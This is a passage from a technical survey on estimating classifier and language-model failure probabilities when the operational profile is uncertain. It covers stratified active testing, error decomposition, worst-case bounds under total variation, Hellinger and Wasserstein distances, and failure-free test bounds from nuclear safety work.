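For duplicate code, random sampling would need about 280 labels to reach an error of 0.021, so stratification saves roughly 80 labels. The gains on the other two tasks are partly an artefact of how records were drawn. According to the paper's overview of the methods, random sampling could draw the same record twice and the stratified method could not. With 200 draws from the 1,255 records of admitted shortcuts, avoiding repeats would alone lower the error by about 8%.

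The form of the estimator can matter more than the choice of sample. In one comparison on duplicate code, the same sampling design had an error of 0.349 with plain importance weights and 0.063 when the weights were divided by their sum.

### Language models

Labels for free-form answers are expensive, which has revived interest in these methods. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, choose questions with the help of a *surrogate*, a cheaper model whose predictions indicate where the large model may fail. The surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and doesn't need retraining as labels arrive. Their method builds on earlier work that draws questions without replacement. *ProEval* (2026) gives the weight of the $m$-th of $M$ questions drawn from a pool of $N$ as

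$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which that question was chosen. If all remaining questions were equally likely, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this weighting to models that write full answers and found that it did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate was often confident on questions that were hard for the larger model. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, so the few that were selected had very large weights.

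They switched to stratified sampling. The surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest are split into four equal-sized groups by how much the answers vary. Groups with more disagreement get somewhat more labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels, and saved 22.9% of labels on average for the same precision. The published allocation rule includes a large constant that prevents any group from getting more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another, which limits both the possible gain and the damage from a misleading surrogate.

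### Unknown selection and rare failures

These corrections require a known selection probability for every demand, but human graders often see the conversations that someone complained about or flagged. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) examines the effect of selective labelling on PRISM, a set of conversations whose users rated every response. With 5% of the responses labelled, the correlation between being labelled and the outcome was only 0.029, but this produces a bias of $0.029 \times \sqrt{0.95/0.05}$, or 0.13 standard deviations. For a service that fails on 10% of requests, this is an error of nearly 4 percentage points. A random sample of 63 responses would typically be as accurate, regardless of the size of the log. In the paper's experiment, moderate bias persisted as the labelling budget grew, and the 95% intervals contained the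 true value much less than 95% of the time.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even with a perfectly designed sample, because labeling suspicious images doesn't show that the classifier is right about the images it classifies confidently. If those confident cases make up 90% of a log and 100 labels among them reveal no failure, the 95% upper bound on their contribution to the failure probability is still 2.7%. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes 27,000 labels with no failures, almost as many as the 30,000 that plain random testing requires.

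## How errors in cell probabilities change the failure figure

Every method of estimating the weights leaves some error in them, and the cell failure probabilities have errors of their own. Write $\hat p_i$ and $\hat\lambda_i$ for the estimates and $\hat\lambda = \sum_i \hat p_i \hat\lambda_i$ for the resulting failure probability per demand. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i \hat p_i \lambda_i$ splits the total error exactly into two parts:

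$$\hat\lambda - \lambda = \sum_i (\hat p_i - p_i)\,\lambda_i \;+\; \sum_i \hat p_i\,(\hat\lambda_i - \lambda_i).$$

The first sum is the error from wrong weights, and the second is the error from wrong cell failure probabilities. Suppose the delivery fleet's assessor puts the share of night images at 7% when it is really 5%, and the failure probability at night at 4% when it is really 5%. The error in the weights adds 0.00098 to the estimate and the error in the night failure probability subtracts 0.0007, so the result is 0.00373 instead of 0.00345, only 8% too high. Because the two errors can partly cancel like this, a total that looks right is weak evidence that the weights are right. If the assessor later corrects the night failure probability but not the weights, the estimate rises to 0.00443, further from the true value.

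### A limit from the total variation distance

The true weights sum to 1, and so do the estimated ones if the assessor has rescaled them. Whatever probability the estimate adds to some cells, it must take from others. The amount moved is the total variation distance, $\delta$. The damage is greatest if all of it moves from the cells with the lowest failure probability to those with the highest, or the other way round, so

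$$\Big|\sum_i (\hat p_i - p_i)\,\lambda_i\Big| \;\le\; \delta\,(\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}).$$

For the fleet, $\delta$ is 0.02 and the two cells' failure probabilities differ by 0.049. The product is 0.00098, which is exactly the error above, because with only two cells, any probability removed from one must be added to the other.

Suppose someone claims a failure probability of 0.0001 and knows that the weights are within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the truth. Without further knowledge, the classifier may always fail in some cells and never in others, so the claim could be wrong by up to 0.05, which is 500 times the claimed figure. An error this large could occur if 5% of demands fall in cells where the classifier always fails and the estimated profile gives those cells no weight.

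Improving the estimated cell probabilities alone is a poor solution. By Canonne's bound, reducing the expected distance between the estimated and true probabilities to 0.0001 takes up to 125 million logged demands, even with five cells. Plain testing would support a claimed failure probability of 0.0001 with 30,000 labelled demands and no failures.

Limiting the failure rate in every cell helps much more. If tests or proofs show that no cell fails on more than 0.1% of its demands, the same distance of 0.05 can change the result by at most 0.00005. If no cell fails on more than 0.01% of its demands, the claim holds whatever the weights are.

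Such limits are easier to establish for coarse cells than for fine ones. In a very small cell, a deterministic classifier is usually either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, so the cell failure probabilities tend to span 0 to 1. Merging cells narrows this range, but errors in the distribution of demands within a merged cell then become errors in $\lambda_i$.

### Why the sum can be right when the weights are wrong

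The limit describes the worst case, and with raw counts the typical error is far smaller. Suppose the assessor knows the failure probability of every cell that contains a logged demand. If $c(j)$ is the cell in which demand $j$ fell, then

$$\hat\lambda = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_{c(j)} .$$

The estimate is an average of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each demand. If the demands are independent draws from the profile, each number has mean $\lambda$, so the estimate is right on average. Its variance is

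$$\mathbb{V}[\hat\lambda] = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i p_i\lambda_i^2 - \lambda^2\Big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n},$$

because $\lambda_i^2$ is never larger than $\lambda_i$. The number of cells doesn't appear in the limit, and neither does the number of empty ones.

Suppose 10,000 demands are drawn at random from 62,500 equally likely cells, and the true failure probability is 0.005. On average, about 53,000 cells receive no demands. The raw shares assign these cells zero probability, although together they hold 85% of the true probability, so the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions is 0.85. The standard error of the estimated failure probability is still at most 0.0007, because the large errors in individual cell weights are unrelated to which cells fail and mostly cancel.

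The right-hand side of the inequality is also the variance from labelling all $n$ demands and counting the failures. Using cells reduces this variance only if their failure probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the cells are so small that each always fails or never fails, the two variances are equal. For the delivery fleet, 1,000 labelled demands give a standard error of 0.0019, while 1,000 unlabelled demands combined with known cell failure probabilities give 0.00034. These figures assume independent demands, so for video $n$ should be the effective number of frames.

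### A rare cell that always fails

Being right on average is not much comfort when the failures are concentrated in a small part of the profile. Suppose one cell has a probability of 0.0001 and always fails, and no other cell ever fails. The failure probability per demand is then 0.0001. In 10,000 logged demands the cell should come up once on average, but the actual count varies:

| Logged demands in the failing cell | Estimated failure probability | Chance |
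|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 18% |
| 3 or more | 0.0003 or more | 8% |

The variance formula gives a standard error of 0.0001, as large as the quantity itself. But if the log contains no demands from the cell, the estimated standard error is zero, as with the missing snow images. It takes about 30,000 demands to reduce the chance of missing the cell to 5%.

The trouble comes from the small total probability of failure, and would be the same if a thousand cells shared the 0.0001. Suppose instead that a million cells, each with a probability of $10^{-8}$, always fail. Their total probability is 0.01, so about 100 of 10,000 demands will fall in them. About 999,900 of the cells will usually be empty, and no single cell's estimated probability will be useful, but the estimated probability of failure will be about 0.01, with a standard error of 0.001.

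### Smoothing moves probability between cells

A smoothed estimate has errors that don't average out in this way. With a kernel density estimate, the cell formula can be rearranged as

$$\sum_i \hat p_i \lambda_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_i k_{ij}\,\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $k_{ij}$ is the share of demand $j$'s bump that lies in cell $i$. Raw counts use the failure probability of the cell in which each demand fell. The kernel estimate replaces it with an average over all the cells under the bump. Smoothing the profile therefore has the same effect as keeping the raw counts and smoothing the map of failures. It does no harm if the failure probability is nearly constant across the width of a bump, but it matters a great deal if failures are confined to a narrow band in which demands are also concentrated.

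The stripe from the discussion of bandwidths, which is five cells wide, shows the difference. Its true probability is 11.8%, but a kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of 0.2 gives it only 2.5%. If the classifier fails on 4% of the demands in the stripe and never elsewhere, the true failure probability is 0.0047. With 10,000 logged demands, the stripe's 1,250 cells hold slightly less than one demand each on average, so the typical error in a single raw share is about 100%. The sum of these shares has an error of only 3%, and the estimated failure probability is 0.0047 with a standard error of 0.0001. The kernel weights look much smoother, but they give an estimate of 0.0010, and a longer log doesn't help unless the bandwidth shrinks.

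Smoothing can be the better choice for the rare cell. If the profile is smooth in that area, a kernel estimate can use the cell's neighbours to give it about the right weight, even when the log has no inputs from it. This isn't enough in the Zhao model, because an empty cell that always fails gets an estimated failure probability of zero and so adds nothing to the failure figure, whatever its weight.

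### Errors that rise and fall together

In the Zhao model's formula for the variance of the final figure, the contribution of the weights is $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[p_i]$. Without the assumption that their errors are independent, it would be

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[p_i] \;+\; \sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_j]\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_i, p_j).$$

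For raw counts, leaving out the second sum is usually harmless. The covariances are negative, so omitting them overstates the variance, but by at most $\lambda^2/n$. For the delivery fleet's 1,000 demands, the standard error comes out 2% too large.

In a kernel density estimate, the errors in neighbouring cells' probabilities are positively correlated because the same kernels contribute to both cells. Suppose 100 adjacent cells always fail, and each has a probability of 0.00001, estimated with a relative standard error of 20%. Together they contribute 0.001 to the failure probability. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the relative standard error of this total is $20\% \times \sqrt{(1+99\rho)/100}$.

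| Correlation between the errors | Error in the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 20% |

Independent errors partly cancel, because some weights are too high and others too low, and the total is accurate to 2%. If the errors are fully correlated, all 100 weights are too high or too low together, and the total is no more accurate than a single weight. In the Siemens example, the bandwidth is 50 times the side of a cell. If the 100 cells formed a 10-by-10 block there, even the errors at opposite corners would have a correlation well above 0.9, so the error in the total would be close to 20%.

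The formula also fails a simple consistency check. If an assessor splits each cell into four equal parts without changing the data or the fitted density, each weight falls to a quarter and its variance to a sixteenth. There are four times as many cells, so the weights' contribution to the variance falls to a quarter and its standard error halves, even though the assessor has learned nothing about the profile. By making the cells small enough, the assessor could bring this part of the uncertainty as close to zero as desired.

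Zhao and colleagues defend the independence assumption as common practice in models that partition the input space, citing a 2020 paper by Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo from which they also took the idea of the partition. Dong and colleagues list that paper among the methods for cases where the profile is uncertain. The papers on both versions of the Zhao model suggest that Bayesian estimators with a joint prior could relax the assumption.

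For counts such an estimator is easy to write down. If the assessor describes the uncertainty about the whole set of weights by a Dirichlet distribution, with prior weight $s$, posterior mean shares $\bar p_i$ and known $\lambda_i$, then

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \frac{\sum_i \bar p_i \lambda_i^2 - \big(\sum_i \bar p_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{n+s+1},$$

which includes every covariance. Splitting a cell into parts with the same failure probability leaves it unchanged, as long as the parts share the original cell's prior weight.

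A Dirichlet distribution doesn't suit kernel weights because it ignores which cells are neighbours, but the assessor can reuse the bootstrap from the single weights. They can calculate the whole sum $\sum_i \hat p_i\hat\lambda_i$ each time they refit the density to a resampled log, then take the variance of these sums instead of adding up the variances from each cell. This requires no extra fitting. As before, the bootstrap doesn't capture the bias from the bandwidth.

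Errors in the cell failure probabilities can also be correlated. For example, if the estimated distance between differently labelled points is too large, the inferred labels may be wrong in many cells along the same boundary.

### The two-dimensional results

Zhao and colleagues applied the variance formula to the Siemens data and to two synthetic datasets in the unit square, one with sparse training data and one with dense. They used 62,500 cells for the Siemens and sparse datasets and 250,000 for the dense one. The upper bound is meant to be the mean plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which gives 97.5% confidence if the estimate is normally distributed.

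| | Siemens data | Sparse synthetic data | Dense synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on test points | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Unweighted average over cells | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Weighted estimate | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Printed variance | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
| Printed upper bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |
| Upper bound recalculated from the printed variance | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0080 |

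Weighting raises the estimate by 64% for the Siemens data, because the classifier's mistakes lie near the middle of the square, where the density is highest. It raises the estimate by 3% for the sparse synthetic data, whose profile is nearly flat, and by 11% for the dense data.

The printed bounds don't follow from the printed variances. For the Siemens data, the printed variance is 0.000004, which gives a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of about 0.0088. The printed bound of 0.004899 is the mean plus 1.96 times 0.000004. The other two bounds fit the same pattern, allowing for rounding. Either the variance column is mislabelled and holds standard deviations, or the calculation left out the square root. Dong and colleagues' longer paper repeats the numbers.

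A wrong heading seems the more likely explanation. The unweighted average of 0.002982 over 62,500 cells is equivalent to about 186 cells that always fail. With so few cells, the independence formula would give a variance of 0.000004 only if each cell's weight had a standard error at least nine times the average weight, but a kernel this wide gives errors of a few percent.

But a standard deviation of 0.000004, less than 0.1% of the estimate, is no more believable as a measure of what the assessor knows. With raw counts and cells that always or never fail, reaching that precision would take about 300 million demands. The figure is so small because the formula treats thousands of strongly correlated errors as independent. If the weights along the failing boundary were all 5% too high or too low together, the standard error would be about 0.00024, or 60 times the printed value.

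The test errors suggest a larger problem. If the test points follow the same distribution as future demands, the share that the classifier mislabels is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability per demand, which the cell model also estimates. For the Siemens data, this share is 0.0180, nearly four times the printed upper bound. In a test set of 1,000 points, that would be 18 errors, while the cell model predicts about five. If the model were right, the chance of at least 18 errors would be less than one in 100,000. For the sparse synthetic data, the test error is almost ten times the model's estimate.

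Zhao and colleagues take the low unweighted average as a sign that the classifier is robust, but the way cells are labelled could also explain it. In a cell without data, a sampled point counts as a failure only if the classifier's prediction for it differs from its majority prediction in that cell, which happens only if the decision boundary crosses the cell. In cells that contain training points, the correct label is available, but the classifier gets 99.95% of those points right. Nearly all of the estimated failure probability must therefore come from cells that the decision boundary crosses, and a boundary through several hundred cells could by itself produce the equivalent of 186 failing ones. A region that the classifier gets entirely wrong adds almost nothing to the estimate unless it contains training points.

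That would be an error in the cell failure probabilities, the second part of the split. Wrong weights could also account for the gap, since a total variation distance of 0.013 would be enough if the missing probability belongs to cells that always fail. The published figures don't separate the two causes. An assessor with the data could separate them by labelling the test points' cells correctly and recalculating the sum with the same weights.

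### Earlier studies of sensitivity to the profile

In the cell model, the failure probability is a linear function of the weights, which makes its sensitivity to one of them easy to calculate. If the assessor overestimates $p_i$ by a small fraction $e$ and scales the other weights down in proportion, the relative error in the failure probability is

$$e \cdot \frac{p_i\,(\lambda_i - \lambda)}{(1-p_i)\,\lambda}.$$

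For the fleet's night cell, the factor after $e$ is 0.71, so overestimating the share of night images by 10% makes the failure probability 7.1% too high. For a cell that fails about as often as the whole system, the factor is close to zero, so a poor estimate of the cell's weight has little effect on the failure probability.

In conventional software, profile errors also affect which faults remain, because engineers use the profile to decide what to test and then fix the faults they find. *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (Musa, 1994) examines how such errors affect failure intensity, the number of failures per unit of running time that users experience. Suppose users would trigger some fault at a rate of $r$ per hour, but a profile error of $e$ means that testers exercise it at only $(1-e)r$. The fault survives $t$ hours of testing with probability $\exp(-(1-e)rt)$.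 If testing with the correct profile would have triggered the fault three times on average, a profile error of 25% makes it 2.1 times as likely to survive, and an error of 50% makes it 4.5 times as likely. This problem doesn't arise when assessing a fixed classifier, but it does when developers retrain the classifier on the failures they find.

Other studies looked at reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the times of failures during testing and extrapolate it. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego generated random flow graphs to stand for programs and introduced errors into the profile. They then computed reliability estimates from the standard Musa–Okumoto and Goel–Okumoto models and from two versions of these that also use test coverage. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile,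 and the researchers called for more robust models.

Loops are one possible source of such nonlinearity. Suppose an assessor estimates that a user asks another question with probability 0.9 after each answer, and 0.1% of answers are wrong. The average session then has 10 questions, and about 1% of sessions include a wrong answer. If the true probability of another question is 0.95, the average session has 20 questions and the figure is about 2%, so an error of 0.05 in one probability has halved the estimate. The cell formula is linear because it counts single demands, but the same nonlinearity would arise if an assessor defined a demand as a whole session and calculated its probability from single steps.

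Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, found that errors in the operational profile did not heavily affect the models' predictions, although the effect depended on how accurately the system had been tested. They applied several growth models during the testing of a software system whose faults they knew in advance, and compared the models' estimates with the actual reliability for different profiles.

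The two findings are compatible, since an error can grow nonlinearly and still be small over the range of profiles tested. The study with known faults is the more realistic check, but it covers only one system. If that system's faults were spread fairly evenly over its functions, the total variation bound would give reason to expect low sensitivity, whatever the growth model. Neither result provides much evidence about a classifier whose failures all occur on a few kinds of input.

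Weyns and Runeson (2007), in *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, replaced repeated experiments with a calculation. They describe the system as a Markov model, with the usage profile giving the probabilities of moving between states, and calculate the statistical sensitivity of its reliability to many changes at once. An assessor can then quickly calculate how uncertainty about the profile affects uncertainty about the reliability. The method treats the changes as independent, so a shift in use that affects many transitions together, such as the start of winter for a vehicle fleet, would need separate treatment.

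### The same model under different mixes of tasks

In an experiment by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which asks multiple-choice reading questions for high-school students. Suppose each test represents one cell, and a share $w$ of a user's tasks resembles BoolQ while the rest resembles RACE-H. The failure probability per task is then $0.091w + 0.448(1-w)$.

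| Share of tasks like BoolQ | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 15% |

From the first row to the last, the profile shifts by a total variation distance of 0.6. GPT-4o's failure probability rises by 21 percentage points. That of Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, rises by less than 4, because its accuracies on the two tests, 90% and 84%, are much closer together than GPT-4o's. An assessor who can place $w$ only somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 therefore has a usable estimate for Sonnet but hardly one for GPT-4o. The comparison between the models is more robust than either figure, since GPT-4o has the lower failure probability only if more than 97% of tasks are like BoolQ.

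The 55.2% figure is somewhat doubtful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rank GPT-4o second of four models when they describe the fitted results for RACE-H, but an accuracy of 55.2% would put it last by 27 points. Their analysis of different task mixes uses 55.2%. If GPT-4o did about as well as the others on RACE-H, its sensitivity to the mix would largely disappear.

Profile errors also matter more over longer runs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. For $N$ independent tasks, this is $(1-\lambda)^N$. With the accuracies above, GPT-4o's probability of completing ten tasks without a failure is 17% in the first row of the table and 0.9% in the last. The failure probability per task little more than doubles between those rows, but the probability of completing all ten falls by a factor of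 19.

In a further experiment, they simulated a system with four kinds of task, a known profile and a true failure probability of 0.4140. They then compared estimates based on the true weights with estimates based on weights that they had perturbed by 20% and rescaled. The table gives the results for a plain Bayesian model with uniform priors. (The printed medians for their own method fall outside its printed 90% intervals in the larger sample, so they are harder to use.)

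| | 1,900 test results | 19,000 test results |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with the true weights | 0.4218 | 0.4072 |
| Estimate with the perturbed weights | 0.4260 | 0.4113 |
| Shift due to the weights | 0.0042 | 0.0041 |

A shift of 0.004 is small, as one would expect, because random errors in a few weights don't tend to give more weight to the tasks that fail. The shift is the same in both columns because more testing improves the $\hat\lambda_i$ but doesn't change the weights. With 19,000 results, the perturbed weights give the more accurate estimate. The test results happened to make the failure probability too low by 0.0068, and the errors in the weights raised it by 0.0041.

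## Bounding the failure figure and checking the profile against new data

Perturbing the weights at random, as in the simulation with four kinds of task, shows how large a typical error is, but a safety claim needs the largest error the evidence allows. If the assessor can put limits on the cell probabilities, the highest possible failure figure comes from the profile within those limits that gives the most weight to the cells where the system fails most often.

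### Moving probability to the worst cells

Suppose each cell probability has a lower and an upper limit. The assessor gives every cell its lower limit. These add up to less than 1, so the assessor assigns the remainder to the cell with the highest failure probability until that cell reaches its upper limit, then to the next highest, and so on until nothing is left. No other profile within the limits gives a higher failure figure, because any further change would move probability from a worse cell to a better one.

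*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this procedure for planning problems in which the probabilities of outcomes are uncertain. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) calls it O-maximization and describes a software package that runs it on graphics processors. Most of the computation is sorting the cells, which is fast even for 62,500 of them.

The table shows it applied to the delivery fleet's 1,000 images, none of which showed snow, using two sets of limits. One set is the imprecise Dirichlet intervals with $s = 2$, and the other is ordinary 99% confidence intervals. Five 99% intervals all hold at once with at least 95% confidence.

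| Cell | $\lambda_i$ | Raw share | Worst case, imprecise Dirichlet | 99% confidence interval | Worst case, confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.0001 | 0.620 | 0.6188 | 0.579 to 0.659 | 0.5794 |
| Rainy day | 0.0005 | 0.310 | 0.3094 | 0.273 to 0.349 | 0.3135 |
| Dry night | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.0649 | 0.047 to 0.088 | 0.0877 |
| Rainy night | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.001 to 0.014 | 0.0141 |
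| Snow | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0 to 0.005 | 0.0053 |
| Failure probability per demand | | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | | 0.0037 |

With the imprecise Dirichlet limits, only 0.002 of probability is free to move. All of it goes to snow, a cell with no observations, which raises the figure from 0.0006 to 0.0016. The figure depends heavily on $s$ and reaches 0.0055 with $s = 10$, the top of the range that seemed reasonable for a count of zero. The confidence intervals leave about 0.10 free, which fills snow, rainy nights and dry nights to their upper limits, and the rest goes to rainy days. Snow still accounts for 71% of the result.

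The assessor also needs a failure probability for every cell, or at least an upper limit on it. If nobody has tested the classifier on snow, the safe value is 1, which makes the imprecise Dirichlet figure 0.0026.

Separate limits for each cell are too loose to be useful on a fine grid. With 10,000 logged demands and 62,500 cells, limits that hold for all cells at once allow each empty cell a probability of up to 0.0014. The unweighted average for the Siemens classifier was equivalent to 186 cells that always fail. If all 186 were empty, they could account for up to 26% of the profile. The imprecise Dirichlet limits are instead too tight, as they were with a million cells.

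Grouping the cells by failure probability before looking at the log avoids both problems. If the 186 failing cells form one group and none of the 10,000 demands falls in it, the 95% upper limit for the whole group is 0.0003. This works only if the assessor measured the failure probabilities without using the log.

### All profiles within a stated distance

The assessor can consider every profile within some distance of the estimate instead of limiting each cell. For the total variation distance $\delta$, the limit on errors in the weights applies again, so the failure probability can rise by at most $\delta(\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min})$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the exact worst case for a general loss. Definitions of the distance vary. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the full sum of absolute differences, which is twice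 $\delta$, so its radius of 0.04 corresponds to a $\delta$ of 0.02.

For 1,000 independent demands in five cells, Canonne's argument gives a $\delta$ of 0.074 with 95% confidence. This bounds the fleet's failure probability at 0.038, ten times the figure from the confidence intervals, although both use the same log and confidence level. The bound is larger because total variation allows the whole error to fall on snow, giving it a share of 7.4%, which a log of 1,000 images without snow almost rules out.

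The *Hellinger distance* takes some account of this. Between two sets of cell probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ it is

$$H = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Moving 0.01 of probability from dry days to rainy days gives a Hellinger distance of 0.008, while moving it from dry days to snow gives 0.071. The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases.

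Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a bound on the average loss over all distributions within a Hellinger distance $\rho$. If the loss is the cell failure probability, $M$ is its largest value and $V = \sum_i p_i\lambda_i^2 - \lambda^2$ is its variance, the bound for any such profile is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \lambda + 2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{(2-\rho^2)\,V} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M - \lambda - \frac{V}{M-\lambda}\right].$$

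The formula holds only up to a maximum radius, which is 0.996 for the fleet. Because of sampling error, shares estimated from a log of 1,000 images are typically about 0.02 from the true shares in either Hellinger or total variation distance. At a radius of 0.02, the Hellinger bound is 0.0012 and the total variation bound is 0.0106. The Hellinger bound rises to 0.0115 at a radius of 0.1.

The formula works without cells. Weber and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box and need only the mean and variance of its loss on a sample, with a correction for sample size. This lets them apply the bound to networks trained on ImageNet. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then $M = 1$ and $V = \lambda(1-\lambda)$, and the fleet's bound at a radius of 0.02 rises to 0.0028.

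The bound is too loose for very small failure probabilities. Without cells, a radius of 0.02 raises 0.0001 to 0.0015. The radius must be below 0.003 to keep 0.0001 from more than doubling. With five cells, getting typical errors that small takes nearly 60,000 logged demands, about twice the number of labelled demands that plain testing would need. The radius also has to cover future changes in use, which can't be seen in the log.

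A *Wasserstein* bound accounts for how far probability moves. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes the radius as a transportation budget. Moving 10% of the probability by 0.01 uses 0.001 of this budget, as does moving 1% of the probability by 0.1. Small shifts of many inputs, such as slightly darker images, therefore use little of the budget.

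To turn the budget into a bound, the assessor needs to know how far an input can move before the classifier's behaviour changes. If every logged demand keeps its outcome when moved by less than $r$, a budget of $\varepsilon$ can raise the failure probability by at most $\varepsilon/r$, because a demand must move at least $r$ to change its outcome. With $r = 0.05$ and a budget of 0.001, the increase is at most 0.02. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses an inequality of this kind in a proof.

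For images, both quantities are a problem. With 60,000 images of intrinsic dimension 13, the distance between the log and the true profile was 0.43, ignoring unknown constants, so the bound would be uninformative unless $r$ were larger than 0.43. Other Wasserstein bounds require a limit on how quickly the network's output can change, and Weber and colleagues note that these bounds become uncomputable or vacuous for large networks.

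### Failure-free tests under a different profile

The bounds so far assume known cell failure probabilities and an uncertain profile. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, start from tests that produced no failures and ask what failure probability those tests support under a different profile. They have nuclear protection systems in mind. At Sizewell B, a British power station, the computer-based protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001.

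Suppose the testers ran $n_i$ tests in cell $i$ and saw no failure. The chance of this is $\prod_i (1-\lambda_i)^{n_i}$, which is at most $\exp(-\sum_i n_i\lambda_i)$. For confidence $1-\alpha$, the assessor keeps every set of failure probabilities for which the chance is at least $\alpha$, so

$$\sum_i n_i\lambda_i \le \ln\frac1\alpha .$$

This is a budget too. Raising $\lambda_i$ by a small amount uses up $n_i$ times that amount and adds $p_i$ times that amount to the failure probability per demand. In the worst case, all of the budget goes to the cell with the most use per test, which gives

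$$\lambda \le \ln\frac1\alpha \;\max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}.$$

If the tests follow the operational profile, every ratio $p_i/n_i$ is $1/n$, and the bound is the usual $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Otherwise, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a cell's share of use to its share of the tests.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests in five classes of demand, only six of them in the rarest class. If the classes occur in use in the same proportions as in the tests, the 95% bound on the probability of failure is 0.001. If the rarest class could account for 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises 51-fold to 0.051, though an exact numerical solution gives 0.040. If any class's share could be up to 0.1 higher than expected, just 300 extra tests of the rarest class bring the worst case down to 0.0023, and 300 extra tests of every class bring it back to 0.001.

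An earlier formula by Ehrenberger multiplies the sum of $p_i^2/n_i$ over the classes by $\ln(1/\alpha)$. It is not safe here because it gives about 0.006, well below the exact bound. Bishop and Povyakalo report 0.0021 for it, apparently without the factor of $\ln 20$, but their criticism holds for either value.

When the assessor knows only that no class exceeds a share $p_{\max}$, each class needs $(p_{\max}/\lambda_{\text{target}})\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests. Setting $p_{\max} = 1$ covers every possible profile. For a target of 0.001 at 95% confidence, that takes about 3,000 tests per class, or 15,000 for five classes. This is practical for a short list of reactor emergencies but not for a grid of image cells.

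Earlier experiments by Bishop show how much the choice of tests can matter. One program calculated reactor power and decided whether to shut the reactor down. After 10,000 tests with inputs mostly near the middle of their range, switching to inputs mostly near the extremes raised the calculated bound on the failure probability 346-fold. Switching to any profile could raise the bound at most 1,059-fold after those tests, compared with at most 6.6-fold after tests spread evenly over the range.

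The same reasoning applies to the delivery fleet if someone labels its 1,000 images and finds no errors. Under the logged profile, the 95% bound is 0.003. Under the confidence limits in the table, snow's share could be as high as 0.0053, and all of it counts as failure because there were no tests in snow. Rainy nights had five tests and a share of up to 0.0141, which adds about 0.0084. The total is 0.014, and the joint confidence falls to 90% because the profile limits could also be wrong.

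On a fine grid, most of the probability lies in cells without any tests, so the bound is close to 1. The requirement of no failures is also an obstacle. Developers can correct reactor software that fails a test and restart the testing from zero, but an image classifier that mislabels 2% of its test images can't meet the requirement.

### Profile uncertainty in a system of language models

In November 2026, Tunctürk and colleagues compared the two sources of uncertainty for a system that decides a substance's hazard statements by a majority vote of their three language models. The interval for the system's failure probability was 0.0010 to 0.0336 for substances with one hazard statement and 0.0443 to 0.0691 for substances with several.

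With the share of single-statement substances fixed at 0.20, the interval for the whole system runs from 0.0357 to 0.0620, a width of 0.0264. Letting the share vary between 0.05 and 0.35 increases the width to 0.0382. The lower end is then $0.35 \times 0.0010 + 0.65 \times 0.0443 = 0.029$, at a share of 0.35, and the upper end is 0.067, at a share of 0.05. Uncertainty about use therefore adds 0.0118 to the width, less than half of the 0.0264 that comes from uncertainty about the models.

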